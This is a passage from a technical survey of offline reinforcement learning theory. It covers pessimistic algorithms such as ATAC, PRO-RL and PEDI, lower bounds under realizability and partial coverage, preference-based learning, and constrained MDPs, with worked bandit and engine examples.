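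CPPO has two main drawbacks. First, it assumes model realizability, which Uehara and Sun acknowledge is a stronger assumption than value-function realizability, because the model must predict every detail of the next state, even those that do not affect the reward. Second, its guarantee can be loose: in finite problems it requires about S²AC*/((1−γ)⁴ε²) records. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, this is 100,000 times the optimal rate, ignoring constants and logarithms.

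The max-min problem in step 3 is also hard to solve for general models. Uehara and Sun offer a Bayesian alternative that repeatedly samples a model from the posterior and improves the policy slightly under each sample. It needs no explicit pessimism, but its guarantee holds on average over the prior rather than in the worst case.

### A game between policy and critic

PSPI needs a well-chosen λ. If λ is too small, the critic can ignore the data and assign a value of zero to everything, and the policy then has nothing to learn from. Cheng and colleagues addressed this weakness in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their algorithm, ATAC, measures each policy's value relative to the behaviour policy. Define

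A(π,f) = E_μ[f(s,π) − f(s,a)]

where a is the logged action. This is the advantage that f gives π over the behaviour policy, averaged over logged states. ATAC is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds:

- The critic, as follower, answers a policy π with the function f^π that minimises A(π,f) + β·E_μ[(f − B^π f)²].
- The policy, as leader, is chosen to maximise A(π,f^π).

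The critic is trained to find a value function under which π compares badly with the behaviour policy, and β controls how closely that function must satisfy the Bellman equation on the logged data.

With unlimited data, the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for every β ≥ 0. The proof is short. Suppose that F contains Q^π for every policy, and that Π contains the behaviour policy, written π_b. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity, gives

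(1−γ)(J_r(π) − J_r(π_b)) = A(π,Q^π)

Since Q^π has no Bellman error, A(π,Q^π) equals the critic's objective at Q^π. The critic's minimum is at most this value, and removing the non-negative penalty cannot increase it, so A(π,Q^π) ≥ A(π,f^π). The learned policy maximises A(π,f^π), and the behaviour policy scores zero because A(π_b,f) = 0 for every f. The learned policy's true advantage is therefore at least its score, which is at least zero.

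The identity requires μ to be the occupancy measure of the behaviour policy or of a mixture of policies. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists this as an extra assumption of ATAC's proof. A filtered or rebalanced log would violate it. With a finite log, the estimated Bellman error of Q^π is of order 1/n instead of zero, so the guarantee weakens by a term proportional to β/n, in addition to the ordinary sampling error of order 1/√n.

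At β = 0, a sufficiently rich class F allows the critic to assign a lower value to any departure from the logged actions, and ATAC reduces to imitation. To compete with the best covered policy, β has to grow with n at the right rate, and the original analysis gives a shortfall of order n^{−1/3}. Much of the gap to 1/√n seems to come from the analysis rather than the penalty. If x is the critic's mean squared Bellman error, the comparison with π* loses at most √(Cx)/(1−γ) and gains βx from the penalty, so the net loss is at most C/(4β(1−γ)²) for any x. Adding a sampling error of about β·V_max²·L/n and choosing the best β gives a total of order V_max/(1−γ)·√(CL/n), the same as for the version space. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a 1/√n rate for a critic with this kind of penalty. This rate omits the logarithm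 of the size of the policy class, which for a general class can grow with the number of rounds.

### Linear programming with density ratios

The linear program for an MDP offers a different approach. Its unknowns are the occupancies d(s,a), and substituting d = wμ, where w is a density ratio, turns every sum into an average over the log. With a multiplier v(s) for the flow constraint at each state, the program becomes

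max over w ≥ 0, min over v of (1−γ) Σ ρ(s)v(s) + E_μ[w(s,a)(r + γv(s') − v(s))]

At the solution, v is the optimal value function and w is d*/μ, which is bounded exactly when C* is finite. The method is partly pessimistic by construction, because an occupancy of the form wμ is zero wherever the log has no data. The objective also has no squared residual, so the noise in s' averages out without requiring completeness.

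A good value of the objective does not guarantee a good w. If v is the optimal value function, then r + γv(s') − v(s) averages zero for every optimal action, and even w = 0, which describes no policy, attains the optimal value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan et al., 2022) introduced PRO-RL, which subtracts a strictly convex function of w, weighted by α, from the objective. Each v then has a unique best w, and the policy follows from π(a|s) ∝ w(s,a)μ(s,a). PRO-RL's guarantee was the first to require only partial coverage and realizability, although the function classes must contain the solutions w and v of the regularised problem rather than Q*.

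The regularisation requires a lot of data. Sampling error in the objective is of order 1/√n, and with curvature α this allows an error in w of order 1/√(α√n). The regulariser also biases the result by about α. Reaching a shortfall of ε requires α to be about ε, so ε is about 1/√(ε√n). This means n has to be of order 1/ε⁶, so reducing the shortfall by a factor of 10 would take about a million times as much data.

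A-Crab (Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao, 2023) restores the 1/√n rate by combining density ratios with ATAC's relative critic. In place of the squared Bellman error, its critic controls the average

|E_μ[w(s,a)(f(s,a) − r − γf(s',π))]|

for every w in a class that contains d*/μ. With w = d*/μ, this is the average error along the best policy's path, which is what the proof for the version space had to bound indirectly through C. The sampling error depends on the variance of the weighted residual, so the mean squared density ratio replaces the maximum. In the first engine log, that mean is 2.97 while the maximum is 4.41.

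For linear MDPs, Gabbianelli and colleagues (2023) solve a version of the program with stochastic gradient steps. They represent an occupancy by its average feature vector, so the number of unknowns depends on the number of features, not states. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ records, compared with 1/ε² for PEVI, but each step takes little computation and the method also works for average reward over an infinite horizon. The program can include further linear constraints, such as a cost limit, which is one reason constrained methods often start from it.

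### What realizability and coverage cannot do

All of these methods assume more than realizability of Q*. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and coverage would not be enough, and Foster and colleagues confirmed this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). Even if the class contains Q^π for every policy and the log has full coverage, any algorithm may need a number of records that grows polynomially with the number of states, or exponentially with some other parameter. In supervised learning, by contrast, a realizable class and data from the right distribution are sufficient. Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that realizability of Q* is enough under a stronger form of coverage, where the log also covers the next states reachable from every state and action.

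Adding completeness removes the barrier when coverage is full. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) resolved an open question by proving that completeness does not remove the barrier under partial coverage when the class contains Q* but not every Q^π.

Their counterexample has three steps.

- At the start, the learner chooses u or v. One of them gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in a group W_A. The other does so with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in a group W_B. The learner does not know which is which.
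- From every state in W_A, the only action leads to a state s_A, and from every state in W_B to a state s_B. Neither gives a reward.
- The last action is x, y or z. Action z gives 0 at s_A and 1 at s_B. One of x and y gives 1 at s_A and 0 at s_B, while the other gives −2 at both.

The log contains u and v equally often, and z is the only action at the last step. The optimal policy reaches s_B and takes z, so C* is at most 2.

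If the learner knew which of x and y was safe, s_A and s_B would both have value 1. Every state in W_A and W_B therefore has the same optimal value, so Q* does not indicate which group a state belongs to. A class of four functions is enough to satisfy both realizability and completeness. But the log contains no examples of x or y. Guessing between them at s_A gives −0.5 on average, so the learner should take z there, which gives 0. This learner loses 1 + Δ by choosing the wrong first action, although the two first actions differ by only Δ under Q*.

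The learner can try to identify the right first action from the rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² records. Or it can look for a state that appears both as the result of u or v and as the start of a later record, which takes about √|S| records when there are |S| states. For Δ = 0.01 and 100 million states, both methods need about 10,000 records, and the number needed grows without bound as Δ shrinks and the number of states grows. Reducing the shortfall to ε takes at least on the order of (1/ε)·min{√|S|, 1/Δ²} records.

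This three-step version would be easy if the log kept whole trajectories, because each trajectory would show which first action leads to s_B. Liu and colleagues extend the construction to longer problems in which trajectories help only if their number is exponential in the horizon.

Bellman-consistent pessimism is consistent with this result because it requires F to contain Q^π for every policy. Under the policy that takes z at s_A, states in W_A have value 0 and states in W_B have value 1. A class that contains this policy's Q-function for every way of dividing a million states between W_A and W_B has ln|F| of at least about 690,000, so the bound of Xie and colleagues also grows with the number of states.

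| The class contains | Completeness | Coverage | Is polynomial data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | Yes | Full | Yes (Chen and Jiang) |
| Q^π for every π | No | Full | No (Foster and colleagues) |
| Q^π for every π | Yes | Partial | Yes (Xie and colleagues) |
| The transition model | Not needed | Partial | Yes (Uehara and Sun) |
| Regularised w and v | Not needed | Partial | Yes (Zhan and colleagues) |
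| Q* | Yes | Partial | No (Liu and colleagues) |

The last row concerns general function classes. For linear classes, Golowich and Moitra proved in 2024 that the same assumptions are sufficient.

### Choosing a policy from a set of Q-functions

The counterexample shows that estimating Q* well is not enough to choose a good policy. The learner can narrow the candidates for Q* to a few functions and still be unable to identify which policy is safe. Liu and colleagues therefore separate the error in estimating Q* from the difficulty of choosing a policy when several candidates remain.

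Papers have used the word "pessimism" for two different rules. Policy-centric pessimism, as in CPPO, assigns each policy its worst-case value and chooses the policy for which that value is highest. Value-centric pessimism picks the candidate Q* with the lowest value at the initial state and then acts greedily on it. Many methods based on Q* use the value-centric rule because an optimal value function does not determine the values of other policies.

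The rules can disagree badly. Suppose there are two actions and two candidates for Q*:

| | Action x | Action y |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Candidate 2 has the lower optimal value, so the value-centric rule selects it and takes y, which loses 1 if candidate 1 is correct. The policy-centric rule compares the worst-case values, 0.49 for x and 0 for y, and takes x, which loses at most 0.02.

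Liu and colleagues propose a rule that recovers this kind of robustness from a set of Q-functions. It considers every MDP whose optimal Q-function is in the set, and chooses a distribution over policies to minimise the largest value of

(shortfall in that MDP) − η · (inconsistency of that MDP with the set)

An MDP's inconsistency is the largest squared average Bellman error of any function in the set, measured along that MDP's optimal policy. If the log covers π*, this error is small for the true MDP, so the true MDP remains plausible under the rule. The shortfall is then at most the minimised value plus η times the true MDP's inconsistency.

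The minimised value is small when the best action in each state is better than the next best by at least Δ (a value gap). With completeness and a suitable η, the shortfall is then of order √(C*/n)/Δ, up to factors of the horizon. Reaching a shortfall of ε therefore takes about 1/(Δ²ε²) records, while the lower bound is 1/(Δ²ε) when the number of states is large. The minimised value is also small when the policy is regularised towards a reference policy, which takes 1/ε² records, compared with 1/ε⁴ in an earlier analysis. The same paper gives the first bound on the data CQL needs with general function approximation. However, searching over every MDP consistent with a set of Q-functions is much harder than picking one function from the set, so the proposed rule is mainly a statistical result.

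### Feedback on whole trajectories

Many logs record only the outcome of a whole trajectory, such as whether a patient recovered. Ren and Xie study logs in which each trajectory has a single label whose mean is the total reward. Their algorithm, OPAC, resembles ATAC, but its critic jointly chooses a reward function and a value function. The objective adds a penalty for reward functions whose sums along the trajectories do not match the labels.

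With n trajectories of H steps, and assuming realizability and completeness, OPAC's shortfall is of order H²√(C*/n), so it needs about H⁴C*/ε² trajectories to reduce the shortfall to ε. When the log records every reward, finite problems with S states need only H³SC*/ε². Ren and Xie prove that the H⁴ factor is unavoidable, even with two actions, deterministic transitions and C* ≤ 2. Roughly, this is because a label can vary by about H, so n labels leave an uncertainty of about H/√n in the reward at each step, and a policy that makes H choices under this uncertainty can lose H²/√n.

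Learning can take far more data if the objective is for every step to succeed. Suppose that one of two actions is right at each step and that the behaviour policy chooses at random. The best policy has a density ratio of only 2 at each step, but one trajectory in 2^H succeeds, and all the others are labelled 0. With 30 steps, a single success would take about a billion trajectories on average. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm can need on the order of 2^H trajectories for this objective. Coverage of single steps, which is enough when the objective is a sum of rewards, is therefore not enough for every function of them.

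OPAC also works with comparisons of two trajectories, at the same rate in H, C* and n, if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. In this model, the probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their total rewards. *OPRIDE* (2026), another method for learning from preferences, builds on Bellman-consistent pessimism.

Developers of language models use the same kind of data when they ask people which of two responses is better. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that a policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward can fail even though the estimate converges, while a policy that maximises a lower bound on the reward succeeds under partial coverage. In practice, developers usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence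 from a reference model instead. Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty is too weak. If a new model always gives a response that had a probability of one in a million under the reference model, the KL divergence is only 13.8, but the χ² divergence is about a million. The χ² divergence plus one equals the new model's average density ratio relative to the reference model, so penalising it directly limits how far the new model can move beyond the data. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation, adds this penalty by changing one function in direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It has a guarantee under partial coverage.

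### The structure of pessimism

A looser bound need not mean a worse choice of policy, because the learner uses Ĵ only to rank policies. So although all the bounds above become looser as Ĵ undervalues the best policy more, they don't establish that pessimism should be as mild as validity allows. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) examines a related effect when a policy has to work in situations missing from the log.

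In the experiment, a simulated arm with two joints must move its hand to the centre of a circle. In training, the shoulder is at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, and in testing it can be anywhere on it. The problem is the same after any rotation, so a policy that learns this symmetry will work from any shoulder position on the circle.

To separate the effect of pessimism from other parts of offline learning, one experiment trains a neural network to reproduce hand-built pessimistic Q-values. Some targets are symmetric, with the same values at all four training positions, and others are not. Both kinds rank the optimal action first at every training state. The targets' largest underestimate of the true values ranges from 0.01 to 10, with 50 runs per setting.

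With symmetric targets, test performance stays close to optimal once pessimism is above a certain level, even when the understatement is ten times the maximum return. Asymmetric targets never perform better than symmetric ones, and their performance falls as pessimism increases. For infinitely wide networks, Weltevrede and colleagues prove that symmetric pessimism of any size can generalise perfectly, provided the best action's value stays far enough above the others. They also prove that much milder asymmetric pessimism can fail in some problems.

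In offline learning, the log determines where pessimism lowers the value estimates, and a log that covers some positions better than others usually produces asymmetric values. Weltevrede and colleagues tested remedies with CQL and with IQL, a method that avoids evaluating actions outside the log. Training the final policy to act consistently on rotated copies of the same state outperformed the other remedies, including adding rotated records to the log.

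The evidence comes from one simulated task with a known, exact symmetry, and the main comparison uses hand-made values that already give optimal behaviour in training. It therefore does not show that large penalties are harmless when the best action is unclear from the logged data. In that case a larger penalty can change which action ranks first, and the suboptimality bounds limit the resulting loss.

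## What constraints do to the argument, and the first pessimistic bound (2019–2021)

Without constraints, a learner only has to rank policies by reward value. With a cost limit, it must also work out from the same logged data which policies stay within the limit. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, believed they were the first to study this problem. Their method is not pessimistic, and its guarantee needs full coverage.

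### A game between policy and price

Le and colleagues treat the Lagrangian J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b) as a game. One player chooses a policy to make it large, and the other chooses a price λ, between 0 and a ceiling B, to make it small. Each round has three steps:

1. Run fitted Q-iteration on the reward r − λ_t c, which gives a policy π_t.
2. Estimate J_r(π_t) and J_c(π_t) from the log.
3. Update the price from the estimated cost, as in any primal-dual method.

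For step 2 they introduce fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which is fitted Q-iteration with the maximum in the regression target replaced by the value of the action π_t chooses. The game stops when neither player could gain more than ω by deviating from its average choice so far. The output is a uniform mixture of all the policies π_t. Each of the m constraints has its own Lagrange multiplier, and the game lasts at most O(B² ln(m+1)/ω²) rounds.

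Write e_FQI and e_FQE for the errors of the two regression methods, and R_max for the largest possible return. In terms of reward and cost, the guarantee is

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ ω + e_FQI + (2+B)·e_FQE

J_c(π̂) − b ≤ 2(R_max + ω)/B + e_FQE

(The theorem's published form adds B times the largest possible cost to R_max. That would make the second bound useless, because it could never fall below twice the largest possible cost. The lemma used in the proof gives the version above.)

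The term R_max/B appears because a policy that exceeds the limit by x incurs a penalty of up to Bx and can gain at most R_max in reward. Guaranteeing a small violation therefore requires a large B, the ceiling on the Lagrange multiplier, but B also multiplies the evaluation error in the first bound. In the engine example, where the maximum return is 10, reducing 2R_max/B to 0.1 requires B = 200, although the optimal multiplier is only 0.609.

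Both regression errors grow with the square root of a concentration coefficient, which is a weighted average, over future steps, of the largest density ratio that any sequence of policies can produce. As in the analysis of fitted Q-iteration, the coefficient has to cover every policy because each π_t depends on the logged data.

Le and colleagues justify the assumption with a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action moves forward and the other returns to the start. Only the last state gives a reward. If the chain has 20 states and the behaviour policy picks actions at random, about one attempt in 524,000 reaches the end. The example shows that some coverage is necessary, but not that full coverage is, because the policy that the log fails to cover is the best one.

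The method did well in two experiments. One used FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses an 8×8 grid with holes in it. The dataset contained 5,000 trajectories from a shortest-path policy with random mistakes added. Le and colleagues limited the probability of falling into a hole to 0.1, about three quarters of the behaviour policy's rate. The learned policy stayed within the limit and reached the goal about as often as an agent trained online without the constraint.

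The second task was a simulated car race with image inputs and limits on braking and on distance from the lane centre. The dataset had about 94,000 records. The mixture broke the braking limit in several early rounds, then met both limits while driving about as well as an unconstrained online agent. A regularised method that used the same Lagrange multipliers in a single run did not meet the limits acceptably. The data for both tasks came from deliberately randomised behaviour, which tends to give broad coverage.

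With a narrower log, the learner can mistake a dangerous policy for a safe one as easily as a poor policy for a good one. If an action incurs a cost one time in five and appears in the log four times, there is a 41% chance that the log shows no cost for it. The penalty on cost then does nothing to discourage the action.

### Why an upper bound on cost excludes the best policy

The obvious pessimistic remedy is to compute a lower bound Ĵ_r(π) on each policy's reward value and an upper bound Ĵ_c(π) on its cost value. The learner then picks the policy with the highest Ĵ_r(π) among those with Ĵ_c(π) ≤ b. Whenever the bounds hold, the learned policy π̂ is safe, because J_c(π̂) ≤ Ĵ_c(π̂) ≤ b.

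The reward guarantee, however, fails. The general argument for pessimism requires Ĵ_r(π*) − Ĵ_r(π̂) ≤ 0, which holds if π̂ has the highest estimate of all the candidates and π* is one of them. In an unconstrained problem, every policy is a candidate. In a constrained problem with a positive optimal Lagrange multiplier λ*, the best policy uses its whole cost budget, so J_c(π*) = b. Any cost penalty then puts Ĵ_c(π*) above b, and the learner rejects π*. More data shrinks the penalty but never to zero, so this happens at every sample size.

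A bandit with two arms shows the effect. Arm A has a mean reward of 0.9 and a mean cost of 0.2, arm B has a reward of 0.3 and no cost, and the limit is 0.10. The best policy chooses each arm half the time and earns 0.6. Suppose that the learner knows the rewards, and that the average costs in the log happen to equal the true ones. If p is the share of A, cost penalties of 0.04 on A and 0.01 on B turn the constraint into

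0.24p + 0.01(1−p) ≤ 0.10

so p can be at most 0.09/0.23, or about 0.39.

| Penalty on A | Penalty on B | Largest share of A | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.535 | 0.078 |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | no policy is feasible | – | – |

In the second row the learner loses 0.065 and leaves more than a fifth of the allowance unused. In the third row both arms appear to exceed the limit, so every mixture of them does too, even though B is perfectly safe. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence for both arms together, a penalty of 0.12 corresponds to about 130 pulls. The learner could therefore see B chosen 130 times without a single cost and still have no policy it could accept. (A penalty based on variance would be smaller here, since B's recorded costs never vary.)

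### Mixing in a safer policy

The proof can be repaired by comparing π̂ with a policy that is slightly more cautious than π*. Let π_s be a strictly safe policy, with J_c(π_s) = b − ζ. Let e* and e_s be the cost penalties of π* and π_s, meaning the amounts by which Ĵ_c exceeds J_c for each. Now consider a policy that decides at the start to follow π_s with probability w and π* otherwise. Its pessimistic cost is

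(1−w)(b + e*) + w(b − ζ + e_s)

If e_s is below ζ, this is at most b exactly when

w ≥ e* / (e* + ζ − e_s)

With w at this value, the mixture is a candidate and the general argument applies to it. If u* and u_s are the amounts by which Ĵ_r undervalues the two policies, then

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ w·[J_r(π*) − J_r(π_s)] + (1−w)u* + w·u_s

In the second row of the table, π_s is arm B, ζ = 0.10, e_s = 0.01 and e* = 0.025, the average of the two arms' penalties. The formula gives w = 0.025/0.115 = 0.217. Multiplying by the reward difference of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.065, which matches the table.

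The learner does not need π_s as an input, because the mixture appears only in the proof. But the log must contain enough data on π_s to bring e_s below ζ, which it does not in the third row of the table. When both penalties are small, w is about e*/ζ. Since e* shrinks like 1/√n, a problem with half the slack needs about four times as much data for the same loss.

In the two-arm example, any log that covers π* also covers B, because π* uses B, but this is not true in general. If a third arm has a reward of 0.7 and a cost of exactly 0.10, the optimal policy is to choose it every time. A log with a million pulls of the third arm and none of B then has C* = 1, the best possible coverage of π*, but the learner cannot certify any policy as safe.

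An online learner can avoid this difficulty by collecting the missing data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its cost. Their algorithm runs this policy until its cost penalty is less than half its slack. It then chooses among all policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and with high probability it never exceeds the limit. The bound on its total loss of reward grows like 1/ζ. If the learner knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, the paper allows some violation but keeps the total bounded however long learning continues.

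Allowing small violations can also save data. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), an online learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best reward if its final policy may exceed the limit by ε. It would need about as many with no constraint. If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, the learner needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, which is 100 times as many when H = 10 and ζ = 1.

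### Charging for violations

An offline learner can make the same concession. In *Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) penalized violations of the limit instead of excluding policies that appear to violate it. Their algorithm, pessimistic dual iteration (PEDI), had the first offline guarantee for constrained problems that makes no assumptions about the dataset's coverage.

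Their setting is more general than a CMDP. Each step has m costs between 0 and 1, and V^π is the vector of their expected totals over H steps under policy π. The aim is to minimise g(V^π) while keeping V^π in a target set W. The function g is convex, 1-Lipschitz and nondecreasing in each cost. W is convex, and lowering any cost of a vector in W keeps the vector in W.

An ordinary CMDP has this form when the first cost is 1−r and the second is c. Then g returns the first total, and W is the set of vectors whose second entry is at most b. The distance from V^π to W is the constraint violation.

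PEDI looks for the policy that minimises

suboptimality(π) + ν · distance(V^π, W)

The weight ν has to be large enough that exceeding the limit never improves the score. Wu and colleagues state that any ν above 1 gives the same solution as the original problem, but the two-arm example contradicts this. With ν = 2, always choosing A scores −0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = −0.1, while π* scores 0. In a CMDP, ν has to exceed the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is 3 in this example. Their theorem uses a larger value, so the mistake does not affect it.

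Neither part of the objective is linear in V^π, so standard planning cannot minimise it directly. Convex duality rewrites each part as a maximum of linear functions, where α and β range over vectors of length at most 1:

distance(V, W) = max over α of [α·V − max_{x∈W} α·x]

g(V) = max over β of [β·V − g*(β)]

Here g* is the convex conjugate of g, which depends on β alone. Once α and β are fixed, only the term θ·V depends on the policy, where θ = να + β. Minimising it means solving an ordinary MDP in which each step's cost is a weighted sum of the m costs. In a CMDP, this sum is (1−r) + λc, and the weight λ can range from 0 to ν, so ν plays the same role as the ceiling B.

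PEDI first estimates the costs and transition probabilities from the log, together with bounds on their errors. It then repeats the following steps for K rounds:

1. Working backwards as in PEVI, estimate the Bellman update of each of the m costs, but add the penalties Γ_h(s,a) and Γ_h^c(s,a) instead of subtracting them.
2. In each state, take the action for which the θ-weighted sum of these values is lowest. This gives the round's policy π_k and a vector V_k of pessimistic total costs.
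3. Move α in the direction of V_k minus the point of W at which α·x is largest. Move β in the direction of V_k minus a subgradient of g* at β. If either vector becomes longer than 1, shorten it to length 1.

The output π̂ is a mixed policy, which picks one of the K policies at random and follows it throughout. In a CMDP, step 3 is the usual Lagrange multiplier update, computed from the pessimistic cost.

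The penalty Γ_h covers errors in the transition probabilities, and Γ_h^c covers errors in the m costs. Wu and colleagues obtain Γ_h by adding up the error bounds for all possible next states and multiplying by H. This penalty is cruder than PEVI's, but it is valid for every value function at once, so the same penalties can be used in all K rounds.

### The proof in two steps

The first half of the proof bounds the penalised objective as a whole. Let V* be the true cost vector of π*, and let V̂ be the average of the pessimistic vectors V_k.

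- When the error bounds hold, every entry of V_k is at least the true total cost of π_k. Raising a cost can never reduce g or the distance to W, so the objective at V̂ is at least as large as the true objective of π̂.
- The objective at V̂ is a maximum over α and β. Because the sequence of α and β produced in step 3 comes from a standard subgradient method, its average is within ε_K of that maximum, where ε_K shrinks like 1/√K.
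- V* lies in W, so α·V* is never larger than the maximum of α·x over W. Similarly, g(V*) is at least β·V* − g*(β). Substituting both leaves

  suboptimality(π̂) + ν · violation(π̂) ≤ ε_K + average over k of θ_k·(V_k − V*)

- In each round, π_k takes the actions with the lowest θ_k-weighted values. By the same cancellation along a trajectory as in the proof for PEVI, only the errors along the path of π* remain, and each is at most twice the penalty.

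The last average is therefore at most

U = 2(1+ν)√m · Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h,a_h) + largest entry of Γ_h^c(s_h,a_h)]

PEDI avoids the boundary problem at the third point. The proof uses only the fact that the true costs of π* are within the limit. The pessimistic costs of π* are above the limit, but this doesn't affect the proof because PEDI never tests policies against the limit.

A bound on the sum does not yet bound each part, since a large violation could be offset by a negative suboptimality. The second half of the proof rules this out. In a CMDP, strong duality gives J_r(π) − λ*(J_c(π) − b) ≤ J_r(π*) for every policy π, so

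suboptimality(π) ≥ −λ* · violation(π)

Each unit of violation can increase the reward by at most λ*. If ν is at least 2λ*, PEDI's penalty per unit of violation is at least twice that increase, so the violation is at most 2(ε_K + U)/ν.

The same step would strengthen Le and colleagues' bound. In the engine problem, a ceiling of 1.22 would be enough instead of 200, provided the regression errors are small. For returns between 0 and 1, Ko and colleagues later set their ceiling at one more than the largest value λ* can take given the slack.

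For a general target set W, there may be no single rate at which violation improves g, so Wu and colleagues use a geometric condition from *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (2021), a paper on online learning. The boundary of the set of cost vectors that policies can achieve must not cross the boundary of W at an angle close to zero. If the two boundaries are nearly parallel where they cross, an achievable vector just outside W can be far from every achievable vector inside it, so a tiny violation could allow a large improvement in g. Let ρ be 2 divided by the sine of the smallest crossing angle. The improvement per unit of violation is at most ρ/2. In the two-arm example the angle is 18.4 degrees, so ρ/2 = 3.16, slightly above the exact rate of 3.

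### What the bounds guarantee

With ν = ρ, the two steps give

suboptimality(π̂) ≤ ε_K + U

violation(π̂) ≤ (2/ρ)(ε_K + U)

where ε_K is a constant times (1+ρ)H√(m/K). This part of the error depends on computation, not data. For H = 10, two costs, ρ = 6.3 and an error of 1, it takes about 11,000 rounds, ignoring the constant.

A small crossing angle makes ρ large, which weakens the reward guarantee in proportion. It barely affects the violation bound, because ε_K and U are both proportional to 1+ρ, and dividing them by ρ cancels most of the increase.

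The user has to supply ρ, which depends on the unknown set of achievable costs. In the third row of the table, where no mixture appeared feasible, PEDI with ν = 6.3 chooses B in almost every round, which is safe but loses 0.3 in reward. With ν = 4, which is above the optimal Lagrange multiplier of 3 but less than twice that value, PEDI would choose A every time and exceed the limit by 0.10. The pessimistic costs are 0.24 for A and 0.12 for B, so with a multiplier of 4, A's higher reward appears to outweigh its extra cost.

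Violations are possible even with a suitable ν, because PEDI may return a policy whose pessimistic cost is above b. When the log contains only the third arm, as in the earlier example, PEDI chooses that arm. This is optimal if the arm's true cost is 0.10. If the true cost were 0.11, the best policy would choose B one time in eleven, and PEDI would exceed the limit by 0.01. After 1,000 pulls the standard error of the average cost is also about 0.01, so no learner could reliably tell the two cases apart. A learner that must never exceed the limit would have to avoid the arm in both cases, and it would need data on a safer alternative. Later algorithms achieve zero violation by using a stricter limit.

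As in the engine example, the limit applies only to the mixture as a whole. In the second row of the table, PEDI would choose A in 39% of its rounds, even though A's expected cost is twice the limit.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under partial coverage, U shrinks like 1/√N for a dataset of N trajectories. Their result applies to linear kernel problems, in which the transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state, action and next state. The bound scales poorly with problem size. A finite problem with S states and A actions needs one feature for each possible transition, so d = S²A, and the number of trajectories the bound requires grows like S⁵, compared with S for the best bounds on unconstrained finite problems.

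Their lower bound resembles the one for PEVI. For every algorithm, there are a linear kernel problem and a compliant log for which the expected suboptimality is at least a constant times

Σ_h E_π*[‖φ(s_h,a_h)‖ + average over s' of ‖ψ(s_h,a_h,s')‖]

Here φ and ψ are the features for the costs and the transitions, and the norms are the same kind as in PEVI's elliptical penalty. Wu and colleagues conclude that PEDI is near-optimal up to factors of the horizon, the dimension and the geometry of the target set. The product of these factors can be very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, two costs and ρ = 6.3, it is about 15,000, before constants and logarithms. The lower bound also does not cover constraint violation, so it leaves open how much extra data a cost limit requires.

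## Zero violation and lower bounds in finite constrained problems (2022–2026)

In finite problems, an algorithm can avoid the small violations that PEDI allows. In *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) proved that deviation-controlled primal-dual learning (DPDL) stays within every limit with high probability. They also proved lower bounds on the amount of data any algorithm needs.

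The setting is a discounted CMDP with S states, A actions and I constraints. The results depend heavily on the slack ζ, and they are easier to compare if the slack is expressed as a fraction of the largest possible cost, 1/(1−γ). This relative slack is σ = (1−γ)ζ. For example, if γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, the largest possible cost is 10 and some policy stays below every limit by at least 1.

### Restricting the search to covered policies

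DPDL starts from the linear program for occupancy measures and adds two conditions on the density ratios:

- d(s,a)/μ(s,a) ≤ ψ for every state-action pair
- Σ d(s,a)/μ(s,a) ≤ kψ, where k = min(SA, S+I)

The user chooses ψ, which has to be at least C*. Chen and colleagues call this restriction deviation control.

The second condition follows from the standard fact that a linear program with an optimal solution has one with no more non-zero entries than constraints. This program has S flow constraints and I cost limits, so some optimal policy uses at most k pairs. In the engine example, the constrained optimum uses three pairs (keeping at low mileage, and both keeping and replacing at high mileage), which equals the number of states (two) plus the number of cost limits (one). If none of the k ratios exceeds C*, their sum is at most kC*.

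Deviation control partly substitutes for a value penalty. PEVI keeps every policy as a candidate and lowers the value estimates of those that the log covers poorly. DPDL discards the poorly covered policies, which in effect creates full coverage, and uses the estimates of the others without lowering them. This is safe because no remaining policy gives any record a weight above ψ, so sampling error cannot inflate any of their estimated values by much.

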